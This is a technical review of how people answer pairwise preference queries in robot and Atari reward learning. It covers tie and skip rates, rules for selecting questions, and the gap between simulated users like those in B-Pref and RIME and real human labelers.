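The highest overall rates come from a study of robot hands. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) had five people watch pairs of simulated hands perform tasks such as opening a bottle or catching an object. The participants clicked "Left" or "Right" for the more human-like motion, or "Not Sure", taking about 10 to 20 seconds per answer. The researchers collected 1,000 answers per round, trained a reward model on only the stated preferences, and used it to adjust the robot's behavior.

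The same five people then compared the adjusted behavior with the original. They clicked "Not Sure" in 52.7% of trials after one round and 50.9% after four rounds. On four tasks that the reward model had not been trained on, the share was 62.1%. The researchers had told people to state a preference only when they saw a clear difference. People told to "choose unless you really cannot" would probably decline much less often on the same pairs.

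Among the 17 training tasks, the final share of "Not Sure" answers ranged from 26% for a pen task to 71% for a catching task. With about 30 trials per task, chance alone could produce a range from roughly 34% to 67%, so the tasks probably differ, but by less than the observed range.

In the final round, people preferred the adjusted behavior in 35.7% of trials, preferred the original in 13.4%, and answered "Not Sure" in the rest. The adjusted behavior therefore won 73% of the trials in which people chose, but only 61% if each "Not Sure" counts as half a vote for each side. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 73% could think that most people noticed an improvement in most trials.

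| Study | Option | Share of answers | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | "Not Sure" | 53% | Adjusted and original robot hands, first round |
| Ding and colleagues | "Not Sure" | 51% | The same tasks, fourth round |
| Ding and colleagues | "Not Sure" | 62% | Four new tasks |
| *CLARIFY* | Skip | 37% | Walking robot, pairs selected by its own method |
| *CLARIFY* | Skip | 47% | Walking robot, pairs selected by OPRL |
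| Kadokawa and colleagues | "Can't decide" | About 60% | Four-legged robot, small reward gaps |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | "Can't decide" | 0% | Four-legged robot, reward gaps above 0.4 |
| *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* | Tie | 11% | Language models, median of all well-sampled pairs |

People decline to choose at rates that vary too widely, even within the study by Kadokawa and colleagues, for a single number to describe. The rate depends on the pairs and the instructions at least as much as on the person.

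These rates suggest that δ = 1 is a plausible setting for simulated users. In the threshold model, a 60% share of undecided answers on exactly tied pairs corresponds to δ = ln 4, or about 1.4. This is a rough lower estimate for those five people, because the four-legged robot's small gaps were not all exactly zero and the share of undecided answers on exact ties was probably higher.

These figures don't show whether the option made people more accurate, because Ding and colleagues, Kadokawa and colleagues and the *CLARIFY* team each gave every participant the same buttons, which left no strict queries for comparison.

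### Ties when people compare whole robots

Recent projects use the same kind of comparison to rank policies, the programs that control a robot. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) collected 8,749 comparisons of simulated robot arms from ordinary users, who could declare a tie. The ranking uses only the comparisons with a winner. Participants also had to explain each answer in writing, and the researchers found that this made the answers more accurate. Studies of trajectory preferences could easily do the same, although writing takes time and so reduces the number of questions a person can answer.

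In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared policies on real robot arms 612 times. They gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100 and named the policy they preferred. They regularly gave both attempts the same score but still clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently.

A person watching may therefore prefer one of two trajectories even when their measured rewards are equal. If a researcher had treated the equal scores as a tie and discarded the pair, or given it a half-and-half label, the data would have lost a real preference about style.

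### Two models that disagree about accuracy

For its rankings, *RoboArena* adapts a model of ties that R. R. Davidson published in 1970. In Davidson's original model, a tie option takes the same proportion of answers away from the better and the worse trajectory, so the ratio of answers between the two stays as it would be under a strict query. This difference from the threshold model matters for near-tied pairs.

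Suppose Davidson's model and the threshold model both predict ties on 46% of pairs with equally good trajectories. At a gap of 2, Davidson's model predicts 57% of answers for the better trajectory, 8% for the worse one and 36% ties. Among people who choose a trajectory, 12% pick the worse one, the same as under a strict query. The threshold model predicts 6%.

The models thus differ on whether people know when they are about to make a mistake. In the threshold model they partly do, because they decline to choose when the difference seems small to them, and a small perceived difference is more likely to favor the worse trajectory. In Davidson's model they decline more often when the true gap is small, but their remaining choices on any given pair are no more accurate than they would be without a tie option. Discarding ties inflates the estimate of β under the threshold model but leaves it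 unchanged under Davidson's.

Kadokawa and colleagues measured high accuracy at small gaps. Without strict answers to the same pairs, this result could either support the threshold model or mean that those pairs were easier than their reward gaps suggest.

To decide between the models, a study would need the same people to judge the same pairs twice, once with a tie option and once without, in random order and far enough apart that they don't remember their answers. Moderately close pairs would require fewer answers than near-tied ones. At a gap where strict queries produce 12% errors, about 380 choices in each format would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 6%. At a gap of 0.2, the models predict 43% and 45% errors, and distinguishing those would take tens of thousands of answers, which might not be practical to collect. The result from the moderately close pairs would then indicate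 how far to trust people's choices on the closest ones.

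## How the choice of questions changes the number of near-ties

Someone with a fixed β makes more errors when they see more near-tied pairs. At β = 1, they would judge 28% of pairs wrongly in a session split evenly between gaps of 0.2 and 2, compared with 12% if every gap were 2. In many studies, a program selects each pair to get as much information as possible from a few answers. One popular selection rule favors pairs that nobody can judge, so the choice of rule affects how noisy people appear.

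### Volume removal

In volume removal, the robot keeps a set of candidate weight vectors, each with a probability. During a Bayesian update, the probabilities add up to less than one until the robot rescales them. This shortfall is the volume removed, and the robot selects the pair of trajectories with the largest expected shortfall.

If the candidates choose A with an average probability of p, the expected shortfall is

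2p(1 − p)

This is greatest, at one half, when p = 0.5 and the robot cannot predict the answer.

If the two trajectories are identical, every candidate gives A a probability of one half under a strict query, so the pair gets the highest possible score. Either answer halves the probability of every candidate, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling then restores the original probabilities, so the robot learns nothing.

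Bıyık and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2019. They compared the identical pair with a pair on which half of the candidates would almost certainly pick A and the other half B. The second pair is easy for the person and informative for the robot, but it also has p = 0.5, so volume removal ranks the two equally. The printed proof mistakenly averages squared probabilities candidate by candidate, which would give the easy pair a score of zero. The formula the robot computes averages over the candidates first, so the two pairs tie.

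Adding an "about equal" button helps less than one might expect. With δ = 1, an identical pair still scores 0.64, close to the highest possible score of 0.67, which goes to pairs with a gap of about 1.3 in opposite directions for the two halves of the candidates. A pair with a gap of 4, which nearly everyone would judge correctly, scores only 0.54.

Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimization, since the search often stops at a locally best pair that is more informative than the global optimum.

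### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues propose selecting pairs by information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

Both terms are entropies in bits. The robot doesn't know the person's weights, so it averages the person's uncertainty over all the candidates.

If the two trajectories are identical, the robot cannot predict the answer, but the person is also choosing at random, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half the candidates clearly favor one trajectory and half clearly favor the other, the robot is just as uncertain but the person is certain, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum. If every candidate clearly favors the same trajectory, both the robot and the person are certain, so the gain is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

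The table shows the cases in between, for β = 1 and two equally likely candidates who prefer opposite trajectories by the same amount.

| Reward gap | Volume removed | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Choosing questions by information gain favors easy ones without a separate term for ease, because a person who is guessing tells the robot little. Designers who want even easier questions could give the person's uncertainty more weight, which the paper mentions but leaves to future research.

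The calculation is accurate only if the robot's model of the person is. A robot that assumes β = 10 predicts 88% correct answers at a gap of 0.2 and calculates that the pair will provide 0.47 bits. If the person's β is really 1, the pair provides 0.01 bits and the answer is close to a guess. A robot that overestimates β therefore asks about more near-ties and gives the answers too much weight.

Information gain also avoids pairs of trajectories that look alike better than it avoids pairs on which a person's likes and dislikes cancel out. In the example of the arm and the box, people who care only about clearance would choose one trajectory and people who care only about lowness would choose the other, so the pair looks like a good question even if the person answering is torn.

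### Later questions are closer

Near-tied pairs should become more common as the robot learns. Suppose a person cares equally about clearance and lowness, and the robot's remaining candidate weights lean equally far toward one or the other. At first these are the two extreme candidates, under which a pair of trajectories has a gap of 2 in opposite directions, and the pair is worth 0.47 bits. If later answers narrow the candidates to within 10 degrees of the person's true weights, the gap for the same pair falls to 0.49 and its worth to 0.04 bits. The pair may still be the best question available, although the person finds it exactly tied.

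In *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), 100 simulated users answered 20 questions about a robot arm and a car, with an "I don't know" option modeled like "about equal". Questions selected by information gain got harder over time, while random questions stayed fairly easy. In the 2019 simulations, information gain led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection and far fewer than volume removal, mostly in the early questions. A person's error rate may therefore differ between a 10-question session and a 50-question session, even if they answer under the same rule.

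A stopping rule can limit these late near-ties. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a threshold based on, for example, the time it takes to answer, and stop when no available question has an information gain above its threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 bits, the robot in the example would stop rather than ask about the pair with a gain of 0.04 bits.

The researchers also tried a cost function that favors pairs differing mainly in one feature, to make questions easier to interpret. These pairs should produce fewer near-ties caused by differences canceling out, because little offsets the main difference. The researchers tested this only on simulated users.

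### What users said about the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in the user study that collected ease ratings. Fifteen people judged the simulated car and tossing robot, and 12 judged the physical Fetch arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions selected by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had selected them.

Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005). The researchers do not claim a significant reduction for the Fetch arm.

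With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction on the arm. Volume removal may also have selected few look-alike pairs for the arm to begin with. In the user study, the arm moved directly to its final position instead of following 19 successive commands, which may have made differences easier to see. The ease ratings for the arm still improved, as they would if information gain mainly reduced the number of pairs that people could tell apart but liked about equally.

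The p-values for ease may be too small. The paper reports a two-sample test, but the 225 ratings each rule received in a simulated task came from only 15 people. If the test treated every rating as independent, it overstated the evidence. A paired test on each person's average rating would have avoided this, and the researchers did use a paired test for the indistinguishable pairs.

At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants compared the best trajectory according to each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This doesn't establish that they made fewer errors when answering information gain's questions. The study did not measure accuracy, and volume removal would have learned less from any question about two nearly identical motions even if people answered carefully.

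In the 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues also report that one participant in a separate study, which used volume removal on the Fetch arm, found it "tricky" to work out what the questions were asking. They take this as a sign that volume removal produces very difficult questions. But the participant also wanted the robot to indicate which trajectory avoided collisions better, so the difficulty may have come from a feature that was hard to see.

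### When several reward models disagree

Programs that learn a reward with neural networks often train several networks on the same answers and ask about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most. PEBBLE, a method that Mu and colleagues compare with S-EPOA, uses three networks this way.

Mu and colleagues argue that choosing questions on which the networks disagree favors pairs with similar total rewards. Suppose one network underestimates the reward gap between A and B by 1 and another overestimates it by 1. If the true gap is 0, they predict a 27% and a 73% chance that a person picks A. If the true gap is 4, the same errors give 95% and 99%, so the networks disagree much more on the tied pair.

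The proof assumes that a network's errors on the two clips are independent. This is doubtful for clips that look alike, because a network that overrates one will probably overrate the other by a similar amount. All the networks would predict 50% for identical clips, so they would agree. Selecting pairs by disagreement should therefore avoid exact copies and favor clips that look different but earn similar totals. Mu and colleagues show a pair of similar-looking clips that the rule selected for a running four-legged robot, but one example doesn't show how common such pairs are.

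Under these assumptions, information gain also tends to favor near-ties. If the networks are the candidates, the information gain is 0.16 bits for the tied pair and only 0.01 bits for the pair with a gap of 4. Each candidate can predict a fairly clear answer to a question even when the real person, whose preferences lie between the candidates, is equally likely to choose either trajectory.

S-EPOA tries to correct for this. Before asking any questions, the robot practices without a reward until it has a varied set of movements, which the paper calls skills. It then scores each pair as

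(1 + difference in estimated reward between the skills) × (1 + disagreement)

after scaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. This favors wide gaps, but it can also waste questions. A pair with the largest difference and no disagreement scores 2, the same as a pair with the largest disagreement and no difference, although the robot already knows the answer to the former.

Mu and colleagues first checked the effect with a simulated user who guesses whenever the rewards of two full trajectories differ by less than 30% of the robot's recent average. In the last two columns, half of the guesses are assumed to be wrong.

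| Task | Pairs it could judge, disagreement | Pairs it could judge, S-EPOA | Implied errors, disagreement | Implied errors, S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | 33% | 48% | 34% | 26% |
| Running walker | 24% | 46% | 38% | 27% |
| Walking quadruped | 36% | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Running quadruped | 25% | 29% | 37% | 36% |

The simulated user followed the same rule throughout, but its error rate on the walker fell by 11 percentage points when the selection of questions changed. The error rate on the quadrupeds barely changed, which suggests that S-EPOA removes near-ties better in some tasks than in others.

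The researchers then ran a second human experiment, again labeling the pairs themselves. S-EPOA and three existing methods each selected pairs, and the researchers gave 20 labels per run in three runs per method. The labels matched the reference reward more often for S-EPOA than for the other methods, which the researchers interpret as a sign that its pairs were easier to distinguish.

This experiment measured agreement with a reference, which the study by Bıyık and colleagues did not, but it was small. Three runs give 60 labels per method on each task. If one method's labels matched the reference on 80% of pairs and another's on 65%, the 95% interval for the difference would be 15 points plus or minus 16. As with the first experiment, the paper doesn't mention blinding the labelers, who may have known which method selected each pair. The result agrees with the comparison of selection methods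 in *CLARIFY*, but some of the same researchers worked on both.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the clips available to it. A robot that has barely learned to move produces many similar clips, so even a good rule can find few pairs that differ clearly. In a simulated test on the running quadruped, practicing skills improved learning even when the robot still selected pairs by disagreement, and adding the new selection rule improved it further.

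### Questions can be hard without being close

Habibian and colleagues tested information gain against a rule that also chooses questions to show people what the robot has learned. In their example, a robot putting away dishes has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. Information gain might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. The robot learns about height from the answer, but a person watching may think it has forgotten where to stack them.

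The alternative adds a bonus for questions that could help a person infer what the robot knows. For example, it might compare two trajectories that both stack the dishes and differ only in height.

Habibian and colleagues had ten people teach a Fetch arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. Participants did each task once with each rule for choosing questions, answering eight questions each time, and could say "I don't know". They rated the questions chosen by the rule with the added bonus as easier to answer (p < 0.01). The test has 78 error degrees of freedom with only ten participants, so it apparently treated several ratings from the same person as independent, and the true p-value is probably larger.

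People found questions easier when both trajectories resembled what the robot had learned, even though this could bring the trajectories' rewards closer together. Ease may therefore depend on more than the reward gap. These questions were probably easier because people had fewer differences to weigh. But the study measured only ease, so people may not have answered the easier questions more accurately.

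### Do easier questions teach less?

A question can be easy to answer and still teach the robot nothing. In simulations by Habibian and colleagues, when the robot chose questions only to reveal what it had learned, simulated users found them easy, but the robot learned no faster than with random questions. For example, two paths that both rise and fall can show that the robot is unsure about height, but if they have the same average height, the user's answer provides no information.

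Information gain avoids this because it favors easy questions only when the robot cannot predict the answer. In the 2019 simulations, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, with and without an "about equal" option. The same was true in the three tasks that Bıyık and colleagues repeated without restricting the search to a fixed list of 500,000 random pairs. The evidence from real people is that they preferred the final trajectories from information gain in the two simulated tasks.

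The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the best next question at each step provably comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. The 2020 article says that information gain has no such guarantee, so the evidence for faster learning comes from the experiments.

The learning results for S-EPOA come from simulated users and are less clear. With 500 answers, its robots earned an average reward of 444, against 404 for SURF, an existing method that selects questions by disagreement. However, SURF's results had a standard deviation of 116. With 10,000 answers, the averages were 569 and 468, but S-EPOA's results had a standard deviation of 197. S-EPOA also learned faster on the running quadruped when the simulated user made no errors, so at least part of its advantage does not come from avoiding wrong answers.

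In the ten-person study, people gave similar ratings to the final behavior that the two rules produced (p = 0.23). This suggests that easier questions do not make the final behavior much worse, though a study this small could miss a moderate drop in ratings.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues make a different criticism in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They argue that information gain can waste questions on weights that hardly affect what the robot does. If a weight matters for only a few trajectories, the robot may ask several questions about it without getting better at ranking most trajectories. They instead select questions that make the remaining candidates agree about behavior, such as how to rank trajectories. In their experiments, this improved learning by up to 85% when the robot transferred the reward to a new setting. They tuned the simulated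 users to answer about 95% of questions correctly, so the experiments provide little evidence about performance when near-ties are common.

A rule by Wilde and others shows a person the best trajectory under each of two candidate rewards. It picks the pair for which following the wrong reward would lose the most reward. This should produce few near-ties under the two candidates, since each must score its own best trajectory well above the other's. But the robot must be able to find the best trajectory for any reward, which is often impractical.

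### Separating the person from the pairs

If the logistic choice rule is correct, the choice of questions changes a person's error rate but not their β. This makes β better for comparing studies with different selection rules, provided they share a reward scale. A session full of near-ties will have a high error rate but provide little information about how noisy the person is. At β = 1, it takes about 42 answers at a gap of 0.2 to estimate β as precisely as one answer at a gap of 2.

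To isolate the effect of question selection, researchers could add the same small set of random pairs to every session, whichever rule selects the rest. Differences on the shared pairs would reflect the people or the interface, and any further difference on the selected pairs would reflect the selection rule. Ten shared pairs per person would be too few to describe an individual, but 40 people would give 400 answers, enough to estimate an average match rate of 80% to within about 4 percentage points if the answers were independent.

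## How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers test most algorithms for learning from comparisons on simulated users, because people answer too slowly. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used up to 80,000 comparisons in a single training run and repeated every run ten times. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 89 hours to make 80,000 comparisons.

A method that handles simulated errors will handle human errors only if the two are alike in the ways that affect learning. Having the same error rate does not guarantee this.

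### How the programs answer

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built six simulated users from one procedure. For each pair of clips, the program works through four steps:

1. If both clips earn less than a minimum reward, it skips the pair.
2. If the reward gap is below a threshold, it answers "about equal".
3. Otherwise it picks a clip by the logistic choice rule, and it can give the end of each clip more weight.
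4. With a fixed probability, it reverses its pick.

Each simulated user has at most one of these imperfections. The error-free user has none and always picks the clip with the higher total reward, even if the gap is a thousandth of a point. Earlier papers had mostly relied on this user.

The logistic user has β = 1 in every task, although the reward scales differ. A 50-step clip of a walking robot can earn about 50 points, and a 25-step clip of a robot arm about 250. The logistic user errs 5% of the time when two clips differ by 3 points, which is 6% of the range for the walker but only about 1% for the arm. The same β therefore makes the user much better at telling arm clips apart than walker clips, because of the reward scales rather than anything about how people judge them.

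The flipping user picks the better clip, then reverses its choice 10% of the time, however large the difference in quality between the clips. Its error rate is twice that implied by Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, because random answers are wrong only half the time.

The "about equal" user never guesses. It calls two clips equal when their scores differ by less than 10% of the robot's current average clip score. If a walker averages 600 points over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip scores 30 points and the threshold is 3. The threshold rises as the robot improves, so the user may choose between two clips early in training and call the same two equal later. A person might well call them equal first and choose between them later, since practice can make small differences easier to notice. Real people also choose wrongly on some close pairs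 even when they could decline to choose, as Kadokawa and colleagues' participants did.

The skipping user applies the same threshold to the clips' totals instead of the gap between them. In the walker example, it skips a pair if both clips earn less than 3 points, even if one is visibly better, and it never skips two equally good clips. In their results, Lee and colleagues describe this user as skipping similar behaviors, but the formula doesn't do that. The labelers in *CLARIFY* skipped more often as the gap shrank, so they would leave out different pairs than the simulated user.

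The short-sighted user multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps then count for slightly more than the other 43 together. Suppose walking earns one point per step and lying on the floor earns none. One walker walks for 40 steps and then lies on the floor for ten, while another lies on the floor for 40 steps and then walks for ten. The first earns four times as much, but the short-sighted user always prefers the second. Its errors are repeatable and can occur even when the clips' total rewards differ widely, so they are not noise in the sense of the choice rule.

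Mu and colleagues wanted errors to occur only on close pairs, so they wrote a simulated "threshold user" for S-EPOA. It compares the total rewards of the full trajectories that the two clips come from. If the totals differ by less than a fraction ε of the robot's recent average, the user picks a clip at random. Otherwise it picks the clip with the higher reward.

ε only determines which pairs count as close, though the paper calls it an error rate. At ε = 0.3, the setting in the earlier comparison of selection rules, the implied error rates ranged from 26% to 38%. In *RIME*, by contrast, ε = 0.3 means that 30% of answers are wrong.

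Comparing full trajectories also means that the simulated user's errors don't depend on how different the clips look. If the recent average is 500 points and ε = 0.3, the user guesses whenever the trajectories' totals differ by less than 150. With totals of 500 and 600, it guesses even when one clip shows a walker on the floor and the other shows one walking. With totals of 300 and 600, it always picks the better clip, even when the clips look identical and their rewards differ by a tenth of a point. Mu and colleagues argue that people judge a robot by its overall effectiveness, but people see only the clips, and the human experiment that motivated this simulated user varied the gap between clips.

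### The same error rate from different noise

Suppose simulated users compare ten pairs of trajectories, five with a gap of 0.2 and five with a gap of 3. A logistic user with β = 1 would be wrong about 25% of the time. So would a threshold user who guesses at the smaller gap and answers correctly at the larger one, and a flipping user who reverses a quarter of all answers.

| Simulated user | Wrong at 0.2 | Wrong at 3 | Wrong overall | Information per answer | Fitted β |
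|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 45% | 5% | 25% | 0.37 bits | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0.50 bits | 1.7 |
| Flipping | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.19 bits | 0.4 |

The values in the information column apply when the program is given the user's error rate at each gap. The program would then need nearly twice as many answers from the flipping user as from the logistic user, and more than two and a half times as many as from the threshold user. The last column gives the β that best fits a large number of answers to such pairs. A program that used β = 1 for all three users would give far too much weight to the flipping user's answers on clear pairs.

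The flipping user is wrong 25% of the time, both on pairs that should be easy and on pairs that the logistic user can barely tell apart. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants made no errors at large gaps, and the match rates in S-EPOA and CLARIFY rose with the gap. People may occasionally press the wrong key, but a constant 25% error rate does not fit these results.

Errors on clear pairs also do more damage than errors on near-ties, so a method's tolerance for flipped answers is weak evidence of how it would cope with human errors at the same rate. Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated walker on 500 answers and raised the share of flipped answers from 10% to 20% to 30%. The walker's average reward fell from 909 to 806 to 493. The success rate of a robot arm trained on 10,000 answers to press a button fell from nearly 100% to 92% to 39%. The steep drop between 20% and 30% is roughly what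 information theory would suggest, since an answer carries at most 0.53 bits at a 10% flip rate, 0.28 at 20% and 0.12 at 30%. Doubling the number of answers at the 30% flip rate raised the walker's reward to 741 and the arm's success rate to 80%.

Suppose a person guesses on the 60% of pairs that are too close to judge and gets the rest right. This person is also wrong 30% of the time. But if the program can tell which pairs are close, the answers carry 0.40 bits each on average, more than three times as much as answers flipped at random 30% of the time. Results for randomly flipped answers would therefore greatly understate how much the program can learn from this person.

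### Filters that look for surprising answers

RIME tries to remove wrong answers before the robot learns from them. Its reward network assigns a probability p to each answer, and −ln p measures how surprising that answer is. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorize individual mistakes, so a very surprising answer is probably wrong. RIME drops answers whose −ln p is above a cutoff that it adjusts during training, except that it reverses and keeps those with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

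The theoretical argument for the cutoff depends on the assumption that correct answers are never very surprising. If the network gives every correct answer a probability of at least 95%, each correct answer has a surprise of at most 0.05 and each wrong one has at least 3.0, so a cutoff can easily separate them. On an exactly tied pair, both answers have a surprise of 0.69, so no cutoff can separate them. Near-ties therefore violate the assumption even when the network has learned the reward perfectly.

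In the ten-pair example, suppose the network has learned the true rewards and predicts answers by the logistic rule with β = 1. A wrong answer then has a surprise of 0.8 when the reward gap is 0.2 and 3.0 when it is 3. Discarding answers with a surprise above 2 would remove half of the flipping user's errors, about a tenth of the logistic user's and none of the threshold user's. Of the remaining answers, 14% would be wrong for the flipping user, 23% for the logistic user and still 25% for the threshold user.

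The errors that the filter misses do relatively little harm, so filters may still be worth using. But because of these misses, their advantage is probably smaller with people than with flipped answers.

The published results fit this reasoning. With 30% of answers flipped, robots trained with RIME pressed the button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. On a hammering task, the success rates were 59% and 9%. When Cheng and colleagues tried the error-free, "about equal", skipping and short-sighted users, robots trained with either method pressed the button almost every time. On the hammering task, the two methods had nearly the same success rates with the "about equal" user (54% and 53%) and the same rate with the skipping user (55%). None of these four users guesses on close pairs, and the comparison does not include B-Pref's logistic user, which does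 guess on them.

Mu and colleagues later ran RIME with their threshold user, whose errors were all on close pairs, and found that S-EPOA did better in most tasks. RIME had done well in tests with flipped answers. Each team had designed its method for the kind of error it simulated, so neither result shows which method would work better with people.

A simpler remedy for wrong answers is label smoothing, which trains the network as if each answer had a 95% chance of being right. Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from it with 10% of answers flipped, and Cheng and colleagues found none on most tasks with 30% flipped. The actual error rate in both tests was well above the assumed 5%, so the results don't show how smoothing would perform with a more accurate assumption.

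The choice of simulated user can also affect which questions seem worth asking. On a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that choosing questions on which several reward networks disagreed produced more "about equal" answers than other selection rules, but also faster learning. This agrees with Mu and colleagues' claim that selecting for disagreement favors near-ties. However, the simulated user who can answer "about equal" reports every near-tie correctly. A person who had to choose would often guess, and the robot might then learn less from the same questions.

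The robot also learned more from the simulated users who answered "about equal" or skipped questions than from the error-free one. One possible explanation is that an error-free choice gets the same label whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or 10, so the network may exaggerate tiny differences. A half-and-half label instead trains the network to predict similar rewards for both options.

### Training with people's answers

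Christiano and colleagues trained eight simulated robots on 700 human answers each and compared them with robots trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from an error-free simulated user. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one.

The comparison is imprecise because each task had only one run with human answers, while the simulated results are averages over five runs. Training also varied more from run to run with a learned reward than with the true one. Contractors who did not know the tasks or the algorithm gave most of the answers, but one of the paper's authors labeled two tasks, a running cheetah and an arm that reaches for a target. The paper compares the trained robots but does not report how often the human and simulated answers matched.

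Some choices in the experiment made it easier for people to agree with the simulated user. The researchers removed penalties for large motor torques from the reward functions, because viewers can't see torque. They also told contractors what to prioritize. For a one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was for the center of the body to move to the right, and the height of the center was the tiebreaker when two robots were roughly tied.

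In seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated answers (40% fewer).

Random mistakes could explain losses of this size. If people chose the wrong answer at the same rate whatever the reward gap, an error rate of 11% would halve the information in each answer, and a rate of 8% would reduce it by 40%. These rates are plausible for people. However, the calculation assumes that learning speed is proportional to information, and people also differ from simulated users in other ways.

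### How much of the difference is random error

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) compared human and simulated answers in nine Atari games. The human answers came from contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning. Each player program first imitated an expert's demonstrations and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most games, human and simulated answers led to similar scores. Human answers led to higher scores in BeamRider, a shooting game, and clearly lower scores in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. They tested random mistakes separately.

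The contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. The researchers then had simulated users make mistakes at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. Random mistakes may therefore explain part of the poor result in that game, but probably not the results in Pong and Breakout.

The paper does not explain how the researchers counted the contractors' mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the game's score, the 5% to 10% also includes comparisons in which people applied a different criterion. The percentages come from Atari games, so they cannot be carried over to robots, but the design would work there too. Researchers could measure one kind of human deviation, add only that to a simulated user, and see how much of the loss in performance it reproduces.

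### People who want something else

The player programs' behavior reflected what the contractors valued. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the program learned to drop the ball sometimes because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the program learned to play passively. They also preferred clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped the program in repetitive behavior.

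B-Pref's simulated users could not have revealed these problems. Five of them rank clips by the same total reward that the researchers use to score the robot, and the short-sighted user differs only in how much weight it gives each step's reward.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) questions the assumption that every moment in a clip counts equally. Its model learns which moments mattered to the person's judgment, and the paper reports success on several control tasks with real human preferences where earlier methods failed. If people respond mainly to critical events, such as a fall or a dropped object, a method that adds up rewards will wrongly count some of their choices as errors. The short-sighted simulated user captures this only when the event happens near the end of the clip.

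A robot can also perform better when people judge it by different criteria than the simulated user does. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which the four-legged Ant robot was standing upright. The robot did significantly better with human answers than with simulated ones, even though the researchers scored it by the simulated user's reward function. That function also included a bonus for standing upright, but the human answers apparently guided training better.

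The racing game Enduro is a similar case. Passing another car earns points, but a program that acts at random seldom manages it. People gave credit for any progress toward passing, so the program got useful feedback long before it scored. It ended up outperforming a program trained with the same algorithm on the game's actual score. Ibarz and colleagues suspect that similar help explains their result in BeamRider.

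A low match rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a badly trained robot. In Enduro, people who favored a car that had nearly passed another over one that had made no progress would have disagreed with a simulated user, which would have rated the clips equal because neither earned points. Those disagreements helped the program learn. In Pong, the labelers who preferred easy hits also departed from the score, but their preferences did harm. Whether such a departure helps depends on whether the behavior people favor leads to the behavior the researchers want.

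### Delays, changes and several people

Unlike people, simulated users answer on schedule. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked at an uneven pace, so many of their answers could cover similar behavior. One contractor strayed from the schedule while labeling the hopping robot, and the robot's progress became irregular. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user labeled new clips after every round of training, while people labeled them about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds. The player program therefore trained longer on an outdated reward when people did the labeling. If these delays mattered, even a person who made no errors would have done worse than the simulated user.

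People can tire or change their criteria during a session, but B-Pref's simulated users do neither. Their thresholds can change only with the robot's performance. A logistic user whose β fell over the session could simulate fatigue, and one whose weights shifted could simulate learning. To choose realistic values for either change, researchers would need data from real sessions in which people compared the same pairs more than once.

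Most simulated users represent a single person, while many human datasets combine answers from several. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as a possible reason why human answers gave weaker results than simulated ones. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which provides a platform and crowdsourced datasets for training from human feedback, warns that the number of annotators and the experimental setup can change the final performance significantly.

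Answers pooled from several people can look like those of a simulated user who flips answers at random, even when nobody made a mistake. Suppose three of four labelers care about speed and one cares about smoothness. When the faster robot is also the jerkier one, a quarter of the answers will favor the slower robot, however large the difference in speed. A filter like RIME's may drop or reverse the answers of the labeler who cares about smoothness, and so remove a real preference.

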